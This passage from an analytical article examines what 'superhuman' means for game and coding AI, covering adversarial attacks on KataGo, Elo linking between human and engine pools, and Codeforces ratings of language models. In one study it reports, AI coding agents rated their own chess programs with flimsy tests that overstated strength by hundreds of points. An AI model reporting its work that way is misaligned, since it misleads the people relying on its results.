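People who still call KataGo superhuman can reply that strength means results in ordinary play, and that the program would overcome its weakness if allowed to learn. Experience partly supports the second point. OpenAI responded to Pajkatt's item within days, and KataGo learned to stop each known attack, though new attacks kept succeeding. However, a rating applies only to the version of the program that played. An evaluator could instead rate a program together with the developers who update it, but the result would then depend on how quickly they respond.

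Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several claims.

| Meaning of "superhuman" | Example | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people in a match | OpenAI Five against Team OG | The program can beat them under the conditions of that match |
| Wins nearly every game against the public | OpenAI Five in Arena | It is better than nearly everyone who took part |
| Has a higher rating than any person | KataGo | It should win most games against top players who play normally |
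| No person can reliably beat it, even after studying it | The versions of KataGo tested so far fail | People cannot defeat it by finding and sharing a method |
| Acts with a speed or precision that people cannot reach | AlphaStar's early test matches, according to critics | It has a physical advantage, whatever the quality of its decisions |

Berner and colleagues call OpenAI Five superhuman because it defeated the world champions. Its two wins are weak evidence of a lasting advantage, since an equally strong team would win both games a quarter of the time. A similar claim can be made without direct play. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI system finished ahead of every human finalist in an AtCoder programming contest, about a year after another OpenAI system had come second.

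*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) bases the same label partly on the 99.4% win rate. That figure is the share of online games OpenAI Five won, though Vinyals and colleagues describe it as the share of players it defeated. 99.1% of teams never beat it. Both percentages depend on who chose to play and how often.

Wang and colleagues call a program "superhuman" if its rating is above the best person's, and "strongly superhuman" if it would win at least 90% of its games against that person, a lead of roughly 400 Elo points. One of their estimates of KataGo's strength uses a chain of comparisons that starts with ELF OpenGo. They assume ELF OpenGo is strongly superhuman because it won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. They note, however, that 20 straight wins establish, with 95% confidence, only a win rate of at least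 83%, a lead of about 277 Elo points. The other steps in the chain rely on adding up rating gaps. KataGo's lead over people who play normally is very likely real, but its size is much less certain.

The meanings of "superhuman" are easily mixed up, as descriptions of AlphaStar show. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher, told Scientific American that he had not expected AI to be "essentially superhuman" at StarCraft II so soon. Yet about 180 people on one server still ranked above the program. Wünsch said that it "doesn't feel superhuman", meaning that a person could in theory match its control.

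### Can opponents prepare for human champions?

Opponents of human champions also prepare by studying the champions' published games and looking for mistakes in their favourite openings. But Bertrand and colleagues' chess results suggest that this rarely changes the order of strength. Strong players' results nearly fit a single ranking, even though frequent opponents have every opportunity to study each other.

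Human champions and programs seem to differ in how strong an opponent must be to exploit their flaws. The Go post predicts that a computer trained against Carlsen would find flaws in his play, but that only another elite grandmaster could use them. This is a guess, since nobody can play millions of training games against Carlsen, but the available human results fit it better than the idea that every champion has a weakness a novice could exploit. OpenAI Five is more like a human champion in this respect than KataGo is, because the people who beat OpenAI Five were mostly very good at Dota 2, while KataGo lost to an adversary that plays like a beginner.

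Champions can also respond when someone finds a weakness in their play. Another commenter expected Carlsen to have an answer ready for a refutation of his opening, and perhaps to save it for an important game. Even without an answer, he could play a different opening the next day. A frozen program can't change its play in response to a loss, so a method that beats it once may keep working for as long as that version is in use. The same method can also beat every copy of that version, whereas other players may not share a champion's weakness.

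Some of this gap comes from the test conditions. A champion who forgot every game would also keep losing to the same prepared line, and a program that learned during a match might stop losing to it. But memory would not remove the difference in how much skill an attacker needs to beat each of them.

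## Linking ratings between populations that seldom play each other

The strongest programs now play serious games almost only against other programs, so their ratings mostly come from those games. Putting those ratings on a human scale requires players or games that connect the two populations.

### Why separate pools have no common scale

Game results determine only the rating differences within a pool, so without shared games the offset between the human and program pools is arbitrary. *CSE702 Week 3*, a set of seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, points out that if all players in one part of the world were underrated by 200 points, their ratings would still work as long as they stayed isolated. Using the same formula in both pools doesn't solve this. Lichess tells its users that ratings from different pools would not be comparable even if every chess site adopted the same system.

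A match between members of the two pools puts both pools on one scale, with some error. If one side wins a fraction s of N games and there are no draws, the standard error of the implied rating gap is about 174/√(N·s·(1 − s)) points.

| Favourite's score in 100 games | Implied gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 35 |
| 75% | 191 | 40 |
| 90% | 382 | 58 |
| 99% | 798 | 175 |

Lopsided matches are poor links between populations because a single game can greatly change the estimated rating gap. If the favourite wins 99 games out of 100 and loses the other, the estimated gap is 798 points; with one more defeat in place of a win, it would be 676. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which has rated chess programs since 1984, regarded matches between opponents more than 400 points apart as meaningless.

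Researchers compare a person with a much stronger program through a chain of intermediate players. Random errors partly cancel along the chain, so four independent links with standard errors of 40 points each give a total standard error of 80 points, not 160. But systematic errors do not cancel, so if every measured gap between programs is 10% too wide, a chain that spans a true difference of 1,600 points overstates it by 160, however many games the programs play.

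### How KataGo got a rating of 4500

Wang and colleagues used a chain of this kind to estimate that KataGo would be rated about 4500 with 512 visits. They started from the best human on the Go Ratings list, who was rated 3845 at the time, and reached the estimate in six steps.

| Step | Change | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo's prototype at 80,000 visits, assumed to win 90% against the best human | +400 | 4245 |
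| ELF OpenGo's final version | +150 | 4395 |
| An early KataGo network, slightly stronger than that version at 1,600 visits and treated as equal at 80,000 | 0 | 4395 |
| The same network at 1,600 visits | −834 | 3561 |
| KataGo's 2022 network without search, which won 27 of 3,200 games against it | −823 | 2738 |
| The 2022 network with 512 visits | +1,762 | 4500 |

Only the first step involves people. ELF OpenGo's 20 wins came against four professionals ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. Those wins support a win rate of at least 83% at 95% confidence. Using 83% instead of the assumed 90% cuts ELF OpenGo's lead from 400 points to 277. This lowers every later rating by 123 points, including KataGo's, which becomes 4377.

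That correction still treats all four professionals as equal to the best human. Only five of the 20 games were against the player who was number one when Wang and colleagues wrote their paper. Five straight wins establish only that the win rate is at least 48%, which does not rule out equality. If ELF OpenGo's lead over the best human is set at −15 points to match that 48%, KataGo's rating falls to 4085. That is still 240 points above the best human, but the paper's statement that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits would no longer be secure. At 128 visits KataGo has two doublings less search, worth at least 150 points each, so its rating would be 3785 or lower, at least 60 points below the best human.

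The final number is less sensitive to errors in the later steps than it looks. The chain goes down 1,657 points and then up 1,762, so most of the error from a stretched program scale cancels. Chess programmers often assume that a gap between programs corresponds to a gap about 70% as large on the human scale. Applying that to every program step lowers the 4500 by only 77 points. The same adjustment would raise the estimate for KataGo without search from 2738 to about 3190, from a weak professional to roughly the world's top 300, because the errors in that estimate don't cancel. Even for the final number, the errors may not cancel, because the steps down and up use different networks and different amounts of search. The 834-point step also extends a trend from 1,600 visits to 80,000, and a 10% error in the slope would move the result by 83 points.

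### Three anchors for one program

Wang and colleagues also estimated the strength, at 800 visits, of the AlphaZero replica that Timbers and colleagues had attacked. The replica had never played a person or KataGo, but published results connected it to two weaker programs with known or estimated human ranks, Pachi and GnuGo. Wang and colleagues added the replica's rating lead over each program to that program's European rating, then converted the sum to the Go Ratings scale using Ilya Shikshin as the link, as in the earlier calculation for the 17-kyu player.

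| Anchor | Human rank of the anchor | Replica's lead in Elo | Replica's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi, 10,000 search steps | 2 dan | 1,868 | 3813 |
| Pachi, 100,000 search steps | at most 4 dan | 1,230 | 3419 |
| GnuGo | 10 to 11 kyu | 2,099 | 3174 |

All three results come from the same program and method, but the first puts the replica just below the best human and the last puts it near 300th in the world.

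The estimates disagree because the rating gaps between the anchors in the program results don't match the gaps implied by their human ranks. In the program results, the weaker Pachi leads GnuGo by 231 points, enough to score 79%. Their human ranks imply a lead of about 870 points, or a score above 99%. The 639 points between those two leads are exactly the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. The mismatch is reversed for the two versions of Pachi, which are 638 points apart in the program results but only about 244 apart by human rank. Shrinking all program gaps by one factor would therefore reduce the second mismatch but increase the first.

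A fourth estimate uses the champion Lee Sedol's 4–1 loss to an earlier version of AlphaGo and puts the replica about 30 points above him. But a 4–1 result is compatible with the winner being anywhere from 160 points weaker to more than 900 points stronger. The estimate also applies the result of a match with two hours of thinking time per player to programs that think for one second, and Wang and colleagues doubt that human strength changes with thinking time in the way a program's does.

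### The Swedish list and human ratings

In chess, SSDF spent years trying to keep its list of programs in line with human ratings. By the end of 1994, its members had played more than 40,000 games between programs, with two hours for 40 moves. These games gave only relative ratings, so SSDF set the list's overall level using several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments. It also had to choose which human scale to use, because American ratings ran about 150 points above Swedish ones.

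SSDF's ratings repeatedly turned out too high compared with human ratings, and it lowered its whole list seven times, by about 280 points in total. In *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026), a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, the hobbyist John Kominek lists the corrections. SSDF subtracted 49 points and then another 23 in 1985, about 20 in 1986, 3 in 1987, 18 in 1988 and 70 in 1989. Around 1995, it wrote that it firmly believed a program would earn close to its listed rating if it played enough games against Swedes. In 2000, it subtracted another 100 points because the top programs were rated too high compared with people.

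Lowering every rating equally does not fix a scale on which the gaps between ratings are too large. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that the best programs on the SSDF list were rated too high and the worst too low. If programs listed at 2600 and 1800 would earn 2500 and 1940 against people, subtracting 100 points from both corrects the first but leaves the second 240 points too low. Tomic thought the ratings were too spread out because the programs shared much the same strengths and weaknesses, so a program with an advantage in one of them kept winning because of it. He proposed replacing the 400 in Elo's formula with a number between 200 and 300 for games between programs, and using games against people to find the right value.

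The ratings that programs earned against people depended on which people they played. Shredder, a leading program, scored 8.5 out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina, although its opponents in one were on average 120 points weaker. Sonas (2003), in *Computers vs computers and humans*, calculated that it had performed at 2740 against the stronger field and 2620 against the weaker one. He also found that top programs did worse than expected when they outrated their opponents by more than 100 points, and better than expected against people rated above 2600. The first effect may have little to do with computers, since human favourites also score less than the formula predicts. Whatever the cause, a program that had played mostly grandmasters would get a higher human rating than an equally strong one that had played weaker opponents.

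In *SSDF Ratings are 100% accurate*, Albert Silver (2004) argued that the whole effort was misguided because the list correctly predicted results between its own members, and anyone who wanted a program's rating against people should test it against people. He was right about what games between programs could show, but wrong to call the pool "completely isolated", since games with people had originally set its level. The games with people soon became a tiny share of the total. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) is based on 162,991 games by 435 computers.

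### Separate lists for the same program

The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which volunteers have run since 2005, are now the usual source for chess programs' ratings. The lists have no current link to FIDE's pool, and they form more than one pool. According to De Billoëz, Stockfish 17.1 had about 3600 points on the slower main list and almost 3800 in blitz. On CCRL's December 2025 list for Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, it had 4081, with a margin of error of 10 points. CCRL adjusts its time limits to the same reference processor, so computer speed does not explain the spread.

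De Billoëz concluded that at least one of the two main rating lists had to be wrong. Kominek answered that both lists can be right about their own players, since no games connect them. The same two programs are further apart on a fast list than on a slow one, because the weaker program makes more mistakes that the stronger one can punish when time is short. With more time, more games end in draws, which pull the score towards 50%. If the stronger program never loses but draws 40% of its games, it scores 80%, a lead of 241 points. If it draws 80%, it scores 60%, a lead of only 70 points.

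Writers still list CCRL and FIDE ratings side by side. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), which rates a language model by its games against Stockfish's skill levels, gives Magnus Carlsen's FIDE rating as 2831 and Stockfish's CCRL rating as 3642. The paper notes that ratings are relative to other players. If the two scales were the same, the 811-point gap would give Carlsen an expected score of 0.9% against Stockfish. The programmer Kai Laskos used a different rule, described in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* (JJJ and Laskos), in which the two scales agree at 2800 and each CCRL point equals about 0.7 FIDE points. That rule puts Stockfish at 3389 on the FIDE scale and raises Carlsen's expected score to 3.9%.

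Nobody has enough recent games to settle the factor. Larry Kaufman, who co-developed the program Komodo, agrees with 70% for some lists. But in *CCRL scaling versus human player* (Picado and Kaufman, 2019), he suggests about 85% for CCRL's slow games, because CCRL's fitting method already compresses the ratings. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, he compares CCRL with CEGT, a list that uses a different fitting method. The two lists agree at around 3500, but CCRL's ratings are perhaps 200 to 250 points higher at the level of strong amateurs.

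The point where the scales meet is just as uncertain. Kaufman thinks CCRL's ratings are too low for programs around 2800, the opposite of SSDF's error. His evidence is old. Junior 5 performed at 2700 in nine games against top players in 1998, and Deep Fritz 10, rated 2830 by CCRL, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006. Neither program ran on CCRL's standard hardware, and Kramnik had special advantages, including months to practise against a copy of the program.

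Stefan Pohl, who runs another rating list for chess programs, no longer ties his ratings to the human scale. He fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks no realistic human ratings exist for programs this strong (Pohl, 2026).

### An older program that outrates its successors

Systematic error can also reverse the order of programs, as Kominek found in an experiment he ran on 1 January 2023 and described from memory three years later. He limited several versions of Stockfish to a fixed number of positions per move and repeatedly doubled the limit. Up to 262,144 positions, he had the versions play one another and used a program from the CCRL list to set the overall rating level. Above that, up to 537 million positions, each version played only against itself at different limits.

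The self-play ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4000 and showed no sign of levelling off, while those of the stronger versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3600. Kominek is sure that version 15.1 would easily beat version 10 if both searched 537 million positions. He didn't report that match, but he later played versions 10 and 11 against each other at that limit. Version 11 scored 55.6% over 648 games, even though version 10 had the higher self-play rating.

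Chance cannot explain a difference of 400 points. The upper part of each curve covers 11 doublings of at least 648 games each, which would give a combined standard error of about 50 points. The likely cause is that newer versions defend better against copies of themselves that search more deeply. Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions since version 12, and Kominek found that these versions could always draw some of the starting positions in his test, so extra search wins few additional games. The older versions kept making mistakes that a deeper-searching copy could exploit, so each doubling added more points, and their higher ratings partly reflected how badly the weaker copies defended.

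The same reasoning limits how far anyone can be rated above a program that is hard to beat. In *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), another set of University at Buffalo notes, Ken Regan considers it plausible that Stockfish 17, with slow time limits and slightly randomised play, could score at least 25% against any opponent. If so, even a perfect player could be rated no more than about 200 points above it. Any larger lead over such a program on a rating list must come from adding up gaps against other opponents.

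### Stockfish's labelled strengths

Besides the skill levels that researchers use as yardsticks, Stockfish has a setting that lets users request a particular Elo rating. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) tested three of these ratings on Stockfish 15.1 by having the settings play one another. They requested 1320, 2000 and 2500, but the program's minimum was 1350, so the lowest setting played at 1350.

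| Match | Games | Stronger setting's score | Gap by label | Gap from the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 against 1350 | 200 | 100% | 650 | more than 690, with 95% confidence |
| 2500 against 2000 | 200 | 93.8% | 500 | 470 |
| 2500 against 1350 | 400 | 93.9% | 1,150 | 474 |

A researcher who tested only neighbouring settings would have roughly confirmed the labels, since the first two gaps add up to at least 1,160 points. The direct match between the highest and lowest settings gives less than half of that. The rating gaps therefore do not add up within a single program, and the chained estimate is wrong by nearly 700 points.

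Stockfish's 2500 setting lost 18 games to its lowest setting, all by checkmate and mostly in long games. Flick and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that the random choice of moves used to weaken Stockfish may weaken it more in long games. They gave the program only a hundredth of a second per move, so the size of the failure may be specific to that test.

*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) found a different distortion in much slower games. The study examined 34 chess programs written by AI coding agents. On its hardware, Stockfish set to 2400 played at about 2050, and Stockfish set to 2600 played at about 2150. The agents had used such settings to rate their own programs, often with only 10 to 30 games per opponent and very short time limits. When Acher and Jézéquel tested the programs against five reference opponents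 under equal conditions, most were 200 to 1,100 points weaker than the agents had estimated. One program with a claimed rating of 2481 was rated 1403.

Repeating the agents' tests did not reveal the error. Acher and Jézéquel reran the original procedure for 11 programs, and nine received new estimates within 150 points of their first. The new estimates were still 348 points too high on average. The reference opponents put all the programs on a common scale, but that scale did not match FIDE's.

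### A conversion formula for Lichess

If enough players have ratings in both pools, one can fit a conversion formula. Computer Chess Index (2026), a rating list for programs, entered 13 bots on Lichess for this purpose and obtained

Lichess rating ≈ index rating / 1.8225 + 987

A point on the index is therefore worth about 0.55 points on Lichess. For a strong version of Stockfish with 3582 points on the index, the formula gives 2952, close to its actual Lichess blitz rating of 2981. The formula is much less accurate at the bottom of the index, where a bot that moves at random has 0 points. It gives that bot 987, but the bot's actual blitz rating was 446.

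No formula that always converts higher ratings into higher ratings could fit all the bots, because the two lists rank some of them in different orders. In blitz, the programs Anodos and Sykora swapped places, with Anodos 63 points above Sykora on Computer Chess Index and 210 points below it on Lichess. Computer Chess Index has not adopted the conversion as a calibration and says the data should be treated with caution.

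Even a perfect fit would give only the ratings of Lichess bots, which differ from those of people on the same site. In the TalkChess thread *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, one contributor notes that the program Zahak was rated 3270 on CCRL but only about 2400 in Lichess blitz. If most of a bot's opponents are other bots, its Lichess rating is not much closer to the human scale than its CCRL rating is.

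### Getting new links

Kaufman proposes using bots that many people play. Chess.com has offered Komodo at a range of fixed levels, each with a blitz rating from games against the site's users. A researcher can match any other program against the appropriate level. Kaufman advises against using the top few levels, since people cheat with computers to beat them, which lowers their ratings. He estimated the highest level's rating from its games against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who scored one point in about 20 games. That result suggests that Komodo led Nakamura by about 500 points and had a FIDE blitz rating of about 3400, but with so few games, the lead could be anywhere from about 190 to 1,150 points.

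Games at odds, in which the program starts with a handicap, could give more balanced scores. A contributor to JJJ and Laskos's thread suggested counting every draw against Stockfish as a win for a 2800-rated player, and thought the difficulty would be arranging even ten games. Ten would be too few, because the most likely result is that the human loses them all. Assuming Carlsen scores only through draws, he would draw 2% of games if Stockfish leads him by 811 points and 8% if Laskos's rule is right, and ten losses is the most likely result at either rate.

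A larger handicap, such as a missing piece, could bring the score close to 50%. But the analyst would need to know how many rating points the piece is worth, which probably depends on the players' strength and the time they have. Estimating that value would add another step to linking the two populations' ratings. The match conditions also have to be stated explicitly. Kaufman, who strongly supports handicap matches, complained that Kramnik's advantages in 2006, which included seeing the program's opening moves during the game, were never acknowledged as a handicap.

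Regan judges everyone's moves with the same chess program, so he doesn't need games between people and programs. Among people, the average size of a player's mistakes falls in nearly a straight line as ratings rise, so one can extend the line to estimate the ratings of stronger players. The estimates for the strongest play vary widely. In classical games from late 2024, the line reaches zero mistakes at a rating of 3193, but in one series of Chess.com blitz tournaments it does so above 4600. Regan explains that the judging program plays at about 3100 to 3200 in the mode he uses, so estimates above 3100 need other evidence. He still considers the method precise enough to tell human from computer play in most cases.

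### Can the order be right if the numbers are wrong?

Even with large linking errors, ratings can show that the very strongest programs are stronger than the best human players. Stockfish is rated 811 points above Carlsen, and Laskos's rule reduces that gap by 253. If the engine ratings are also 280 points too high, as much as SSDF removed from its list in all its corrections, Stockfish would still be 278 points ahead and would be expected to score 83% against Carlsen. The errors would have to be larger than this, and all in the same direction, for the two to be equal.

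The case for KataGo depends less on the size of its rating lead. At 512 visits it is rated 655 points above the best human, but the anchors for the AlphaZero replica disagreed by almost as much. However, ELF OpenGo's 20 wins against professionals are direct evidence of its strength against humans, and KataGo is stronger than ELF OpenGo. KataGo can also search more, and at 4,096 visits its estimated rating is about 450 points higher. KataGo is therefore stronger than the best humans in normal play, even if the figure of 4500 is inaccurate.

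Closer to human level, the ranking of programs against people is no longer reliable. Whether the AlphaZero replica is stronger than the world's 100th-best player depends on the choice of anchor. The difference between CCRL and CEGT is large enough to move a program from below a strong amateur to above one. Much research on chess-playing AI falls in this range. *Mixture of Masters* notes that the literature most often tests models against Stockfish's two lowest skill levels, nominally rated 1,320 and 1,468. A model that beats one and loses to the other clearly ranks between them, but if the link between engine and human ratings is off by a few hundred points, the model could be anywhere from a beginner to a good club player.

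## Contest ratings for language models on Codeforces

Programming contests can put AI systems and people on the same rating scale without games between them, because a language model can be placed in a past contest's standings among people whose ratings are known. Most such ratings are based on Codeforces, a site that holds frequent contests and rates the people who enter them.

### From a place to a rating

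Codeforces applies the Elo formula to every pair of contestants, so the gap between two ratings gives the probability that one will finish ahead of the other. For a contestant rated r, adding up these probabilities over all the others gives an expected place:

expected place = 1 + Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

Each term is the probability that contestant i, rated r_i, finishes ahead. In an example from Codeforces, the user tourist was rated 3503 before one contest and had an expected place of about 1.7.

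After a contest, Codeforces takes the geometric mean of a contestant's expected and actual places and finds the rating R at which the expected place would equal that mean. Someone who was expected to come 200th and comes 50th has a mean of 100, so R is the rating of a person expected to come 100th. The new rating is halfway between the old one and R. The latest contest therefore counts for roughly a quarter of the new rating, as rng_58 (2017) points out in *Thoughts on Codeforces Rating System*.

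Evaluators of language models usually skip the gradual update. They insert the model's result into the standings and solve for the r whose expected place equals the place it took. Suppose 100 people enter a contest, of whom 10 are rated 2000, 30 are rated 1600 and 60 are rated 1200, and the model comes 21st. Then the sum must equal 20:

10 / (1 + 10^((r − 2000)/400)) + 30 / (1 + 10^((r − 1600)/400)) + 60 / (1 + 10^((r − 1200)/400)) = 20

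The left side falls as r rises, so a computer can find r by trying values and repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. At r = 1740 the three terms are 8.2, 9.3 and 2.6, which add up to 20 apart from rounding, so the model's rating for this contest is 1740.

Small changes in rank near the top have large effects on the rating. Second place in the same field gives a rating of about 2443. First place gives no finite rating, because the sum would have to be zero. The same problem arises for a chess program that wins every game.

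### CodeElo and the rating of o3

*CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turned this calculation into a standard test. The researchers used 387 problems from 54 contests held from May to November 2024. A bot submitted each model's programs to Codeforces, where they were run on the same hidden tests as people's programs. Each model had eight attempts per problem. Failed attempts before a success lowered a model's score, as they do for people, but the researchers assumed that models submit everything in the first minute. They averaged the results over all the contests.

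OpenAI's o1-mini came first with a rating of 1578, above about 89% of people on the site. Most of the 33 models could not reliably solve even the easiest problems. The equation in the paper leaves out the 1 in the Codeforces formula. Omitting it would lower the model's rating in the example above by less than 20 points, but it would also give first place a finite rating of 2443.

Quan and colleagues offer a proof that their average has the same expected value as an official rating, with less random variation. They assume that a model's results have the same distribution in every contest, and they explicitly set aside differences between divisions. Codeforces divides contests by difficulty, from Division 1, for people rated at least 1900, down to Division 4, for people rated up to about 1400. Some contests combine Divisions 1 and 2. The differences between divisions were large, with o1-mini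 averaging 1906 in Division 3 and 1197 in combined contests.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for a much stronger model, o3. Its later paper, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), gives 2724 for an early version and explains the method. OpenAI simulated 12 contests from Division 1 or combined rounds. For each problem, o3 produced 1,162 candidate programs, and a learned scoring function chose ten to submit. The problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed all the tests. OpenAI then found the rating that made o3's places in the 12 contests most probable, and checked that the same procedure recovered people's known ratings.

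By this estimate, o3 ranked among the top 200 active contestants in the world. The very best human contestants were still well ahead and solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

### Easy problems in the first minute

The Codeforces user djm03178 explains in a scoring guide that in most of the harder contests, the points a contestant can earn for a problem fall every minute until they solve it. In the easier divisions, contestants are ranked by the number of problems they solve, and time counts only as a penalty. A fast model can gain under either rule.

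Before OpenAI published its method, another user examined how much it might gain. In *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, raoxj (2024) looked up the score needed for a 2727 performance in eight recent contests. The analysis assumed that a model solves problems in order of difficulty, and that it correctly solves every problem within its ability in the first minute. In a three-hour contest, a solution in the last minute earns only about 52% of the points it would earn at the start.

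Codeforces also rates problems, and a person rated 2700 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2700. But raoxj found that a model could match a 2727 contestant without solving any problem rated that high. In one Division 1 round, it needed to solve the first two problems immediately and have an 83% chance of solving the third, which was rated 2100. In all seven contests for which problem ratings were available, the hardest problem the model needed was rated between 2100 and 2500. Assuming one wrong submission per problem raised the success rate the model would need on that problem, but did not require it to solve a harder one.

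OpenAI's method avoided most of this speed advantage. For each problem o3 solved, it received the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI says that using o3's real speed, with enough computers running in parallel, would have produced a higher rating. CodeElo, by contrast, assumes instant solutions. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng et al., 2025) puts the benefit of that assumption at 200 to 300 points.

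The results for individual problems also show that o3's rating came partly from hard problems. It solved 11 of the 15 problems rated from 2600 to 2900, while a person rated 2724 would be expected to solve about seven. But that success depended heavily on repeated attempts. With one program per problem picked at random from its samples, o3 would have solved about three of the 15, and with ten picked at random, about six. It solved 11 when the ten best-looking programs were chosen from 1,162 for each problem.

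People can also discard an idea and submit again, so retries are not unfair in themselves. But a rating earned with retries describes the model together with its number of samples and its way of choosing among them. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that one setting of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 1793 with one attempt per problem to 2334 with ten. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with repeated attempts and access to a terminal, where it could run its programs before submitting them. The researchers suspect that the terminal explains most of the remaining gap, but did not test this.

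### Problem types and kinds of error

A person's rating summarises performance on many kinds of problem. For LiveCodeBench Pro, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues had medallists from international programming contests label 584 problems by the techniques and kind of thinking they require. The researchers then estimated a separate rating for each model on each type of problem. They treated each problem as an opponent with its own rating and counted only whether the model's single attempt solved it, rather than using places in the standings.

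The best model tested, o4-mini-high, was rated 2116 overall. Its rating was above 2400, the threshold for grandmaster, on combinatorics, dynamic programming and segment trees, a standard data structure. Knowing established methods and reasoning systematically through many steps help with these problems. Its rating fell to about 1500 on interactive problems, in which a program must exchange messages with the judge. Most models were rated below 1500 on game theory and on problems that depend on spotting one unusual idea. Human ratings varied less between problem types.

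The medallists also compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the algorithm's logic and 25 fewer in turning a plan into code. It also submitted 45 more programs that failed the examples printed in the problem statement, partly because it could not run its code first. So the model and people of similar rating tended to fail for different reasons.

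This evidence is from mid-2025, when no model in the study solved any problem rated above 3000. Its account of what models cannot do has dated quickly, but its finding that their performance is uneven has held up better. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which reports a later model's results in 40 contests, describes high placements in some Division 1 rounds but continuing weakness on interactive and constructive problems.

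OpenAI's o3 also had uneven results. In one contest it solved a problem rated 2800 but failed a problem rated 2000, where only one of the 1,162 programs it wrote was correct. A person with o3's rating of 2724 should solve a problem rated 2000 about 98% of the time.

### Why one model can have several ratings

In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model's rating depends on details that evaluators often leave out. They collected 37 contests from 2025 and tested five models on eight of them, two from each division. The models were DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235b, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini.

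The first detail is the order of submissions. If a model writes several programs for a problem and one is correct, each wrong program submitted before it adds a penalty. On one Division 2 contest, moving from the best order to the worst lowered Qwen3's rating by 394 points, but the effect was usually much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average difference was 17 points in the test with the fewest programs per problem and 70 in the test with the most. The difference grew because more programs allow more failures before the first success.

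The choice of contests affected the ratings more. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1122 points. Kimi K2's rating was 2388.5 in Division 1 and 1500.5 in Division 4.

One reason is that a weak field limits how high a model can be rated. If 100 people all rated 1200 enter a contest, second place gives a rating of only 1998, compared with 2443 in the stronger field of the earlier example. A model that solves every problem immediately can't finish higher than first, however many harder problems it could have solved. Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2 both had exactly 1500.5 in Division 4, which seems to reflect such a limit rather than equal skill. The limit may come partly from the calculation, because the search that Zheng, Dong and colleagues describe appears to stop at the highest rating in the field. In CodeElo's contests, o1-mini averaged 1792 in the same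 division.

Ratings based on problem difficulty don't have this ceiling in the same form. LiveCodeBench Pro rated o4-mini-high at 2052 in Division 4 and 2040 in Division 1.

A ceiling cannot explain DeepSeek v3.1's rating of 948, since other models did far better in the same contests. A more likely cause is that many people solve nearly every problem in an easy contest, so a model that fails one or two drops many places. In a hard contest, solving a single problem can move a model up many places. DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run of a Division 1 contest and none in another, and its two ratings for that contest differed by 1,348 points.

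Random variation between runs also affected the averages. Zheng, Dong and colleagues ran each model on the same eight contests three times. MiniMax-M2's average fell 349 points, from 1832 on the first run to 1483 on the third. Kimi K2's averages stayed within 29 points of one another.

These are the largest differences the study found, and its samples were small. Quan and colleagues report that a model's ratings in separate contests typically have a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points. Averaging eight ratings leaves a standard error of roughly 105 to 175 points, while averaging 54 leaves 40 to 70. With two contests per division, one unlucky problem can produce a gap of several hundred points. Zheng, Dong and colleagues also judged the programs with tests written by a language model, which may have missed some errors the official tests would catch. Their results are good evidence against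 trusting ratings from a handful of contests, but weaker evidence about how much a careful average would change.

Their paper opens with a case from outside their experiment. DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2029 for its model R1 and later reported 1530 for the same version. LiveCodeBench Pro used a different method and reported 1442. A 499-point difference would normally mean that the higher-rated of two models finishes ahead 95% of the time. Nobody has shown which settings account for the difference between DeepSeek's two ratings.

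### Ratings and live contests in 2026

By 2026, estimated ratings for leading models had passed o3's, which was already very high by human standards. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) puts a person rated 2700 above about 99.9% of competitors. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3 ranked 175th in the world and that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think later reached 8th, though on past problems rather than in live contests. Estimates from past contests are not official ratings. *Solvita* (2026), which inserts AI agents into the public standings of recent rounds, presents its figures as comparable with human ratings but not as the ratings of real accounts.

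Easier contests can hardly measure models at this level. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which used Division 2 problems, warns that top models do so well on them that their ratings may be statistical outliers. The arithmetic supports this, because when a model is far above the whole field, halving the number of people ahead of it raises its rating by about 120 points. A single penalty can decide whether one person or two finish ahead of the model, and so can move its rating by that much.

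Official ratings for models are rare because Codeforces, according to The Decoder, banned AI systems from its contests in 2024. Li and colleagues nevertheless entered their own system, GrandCode, in three live rounds in March 2026, each time under a different account name. It finished first in all three, ahead of people with the site's highest titles. In the combined round, open to every level, it solved every problem in 1 hour 41 minutes, within a limit of two and a half hours.

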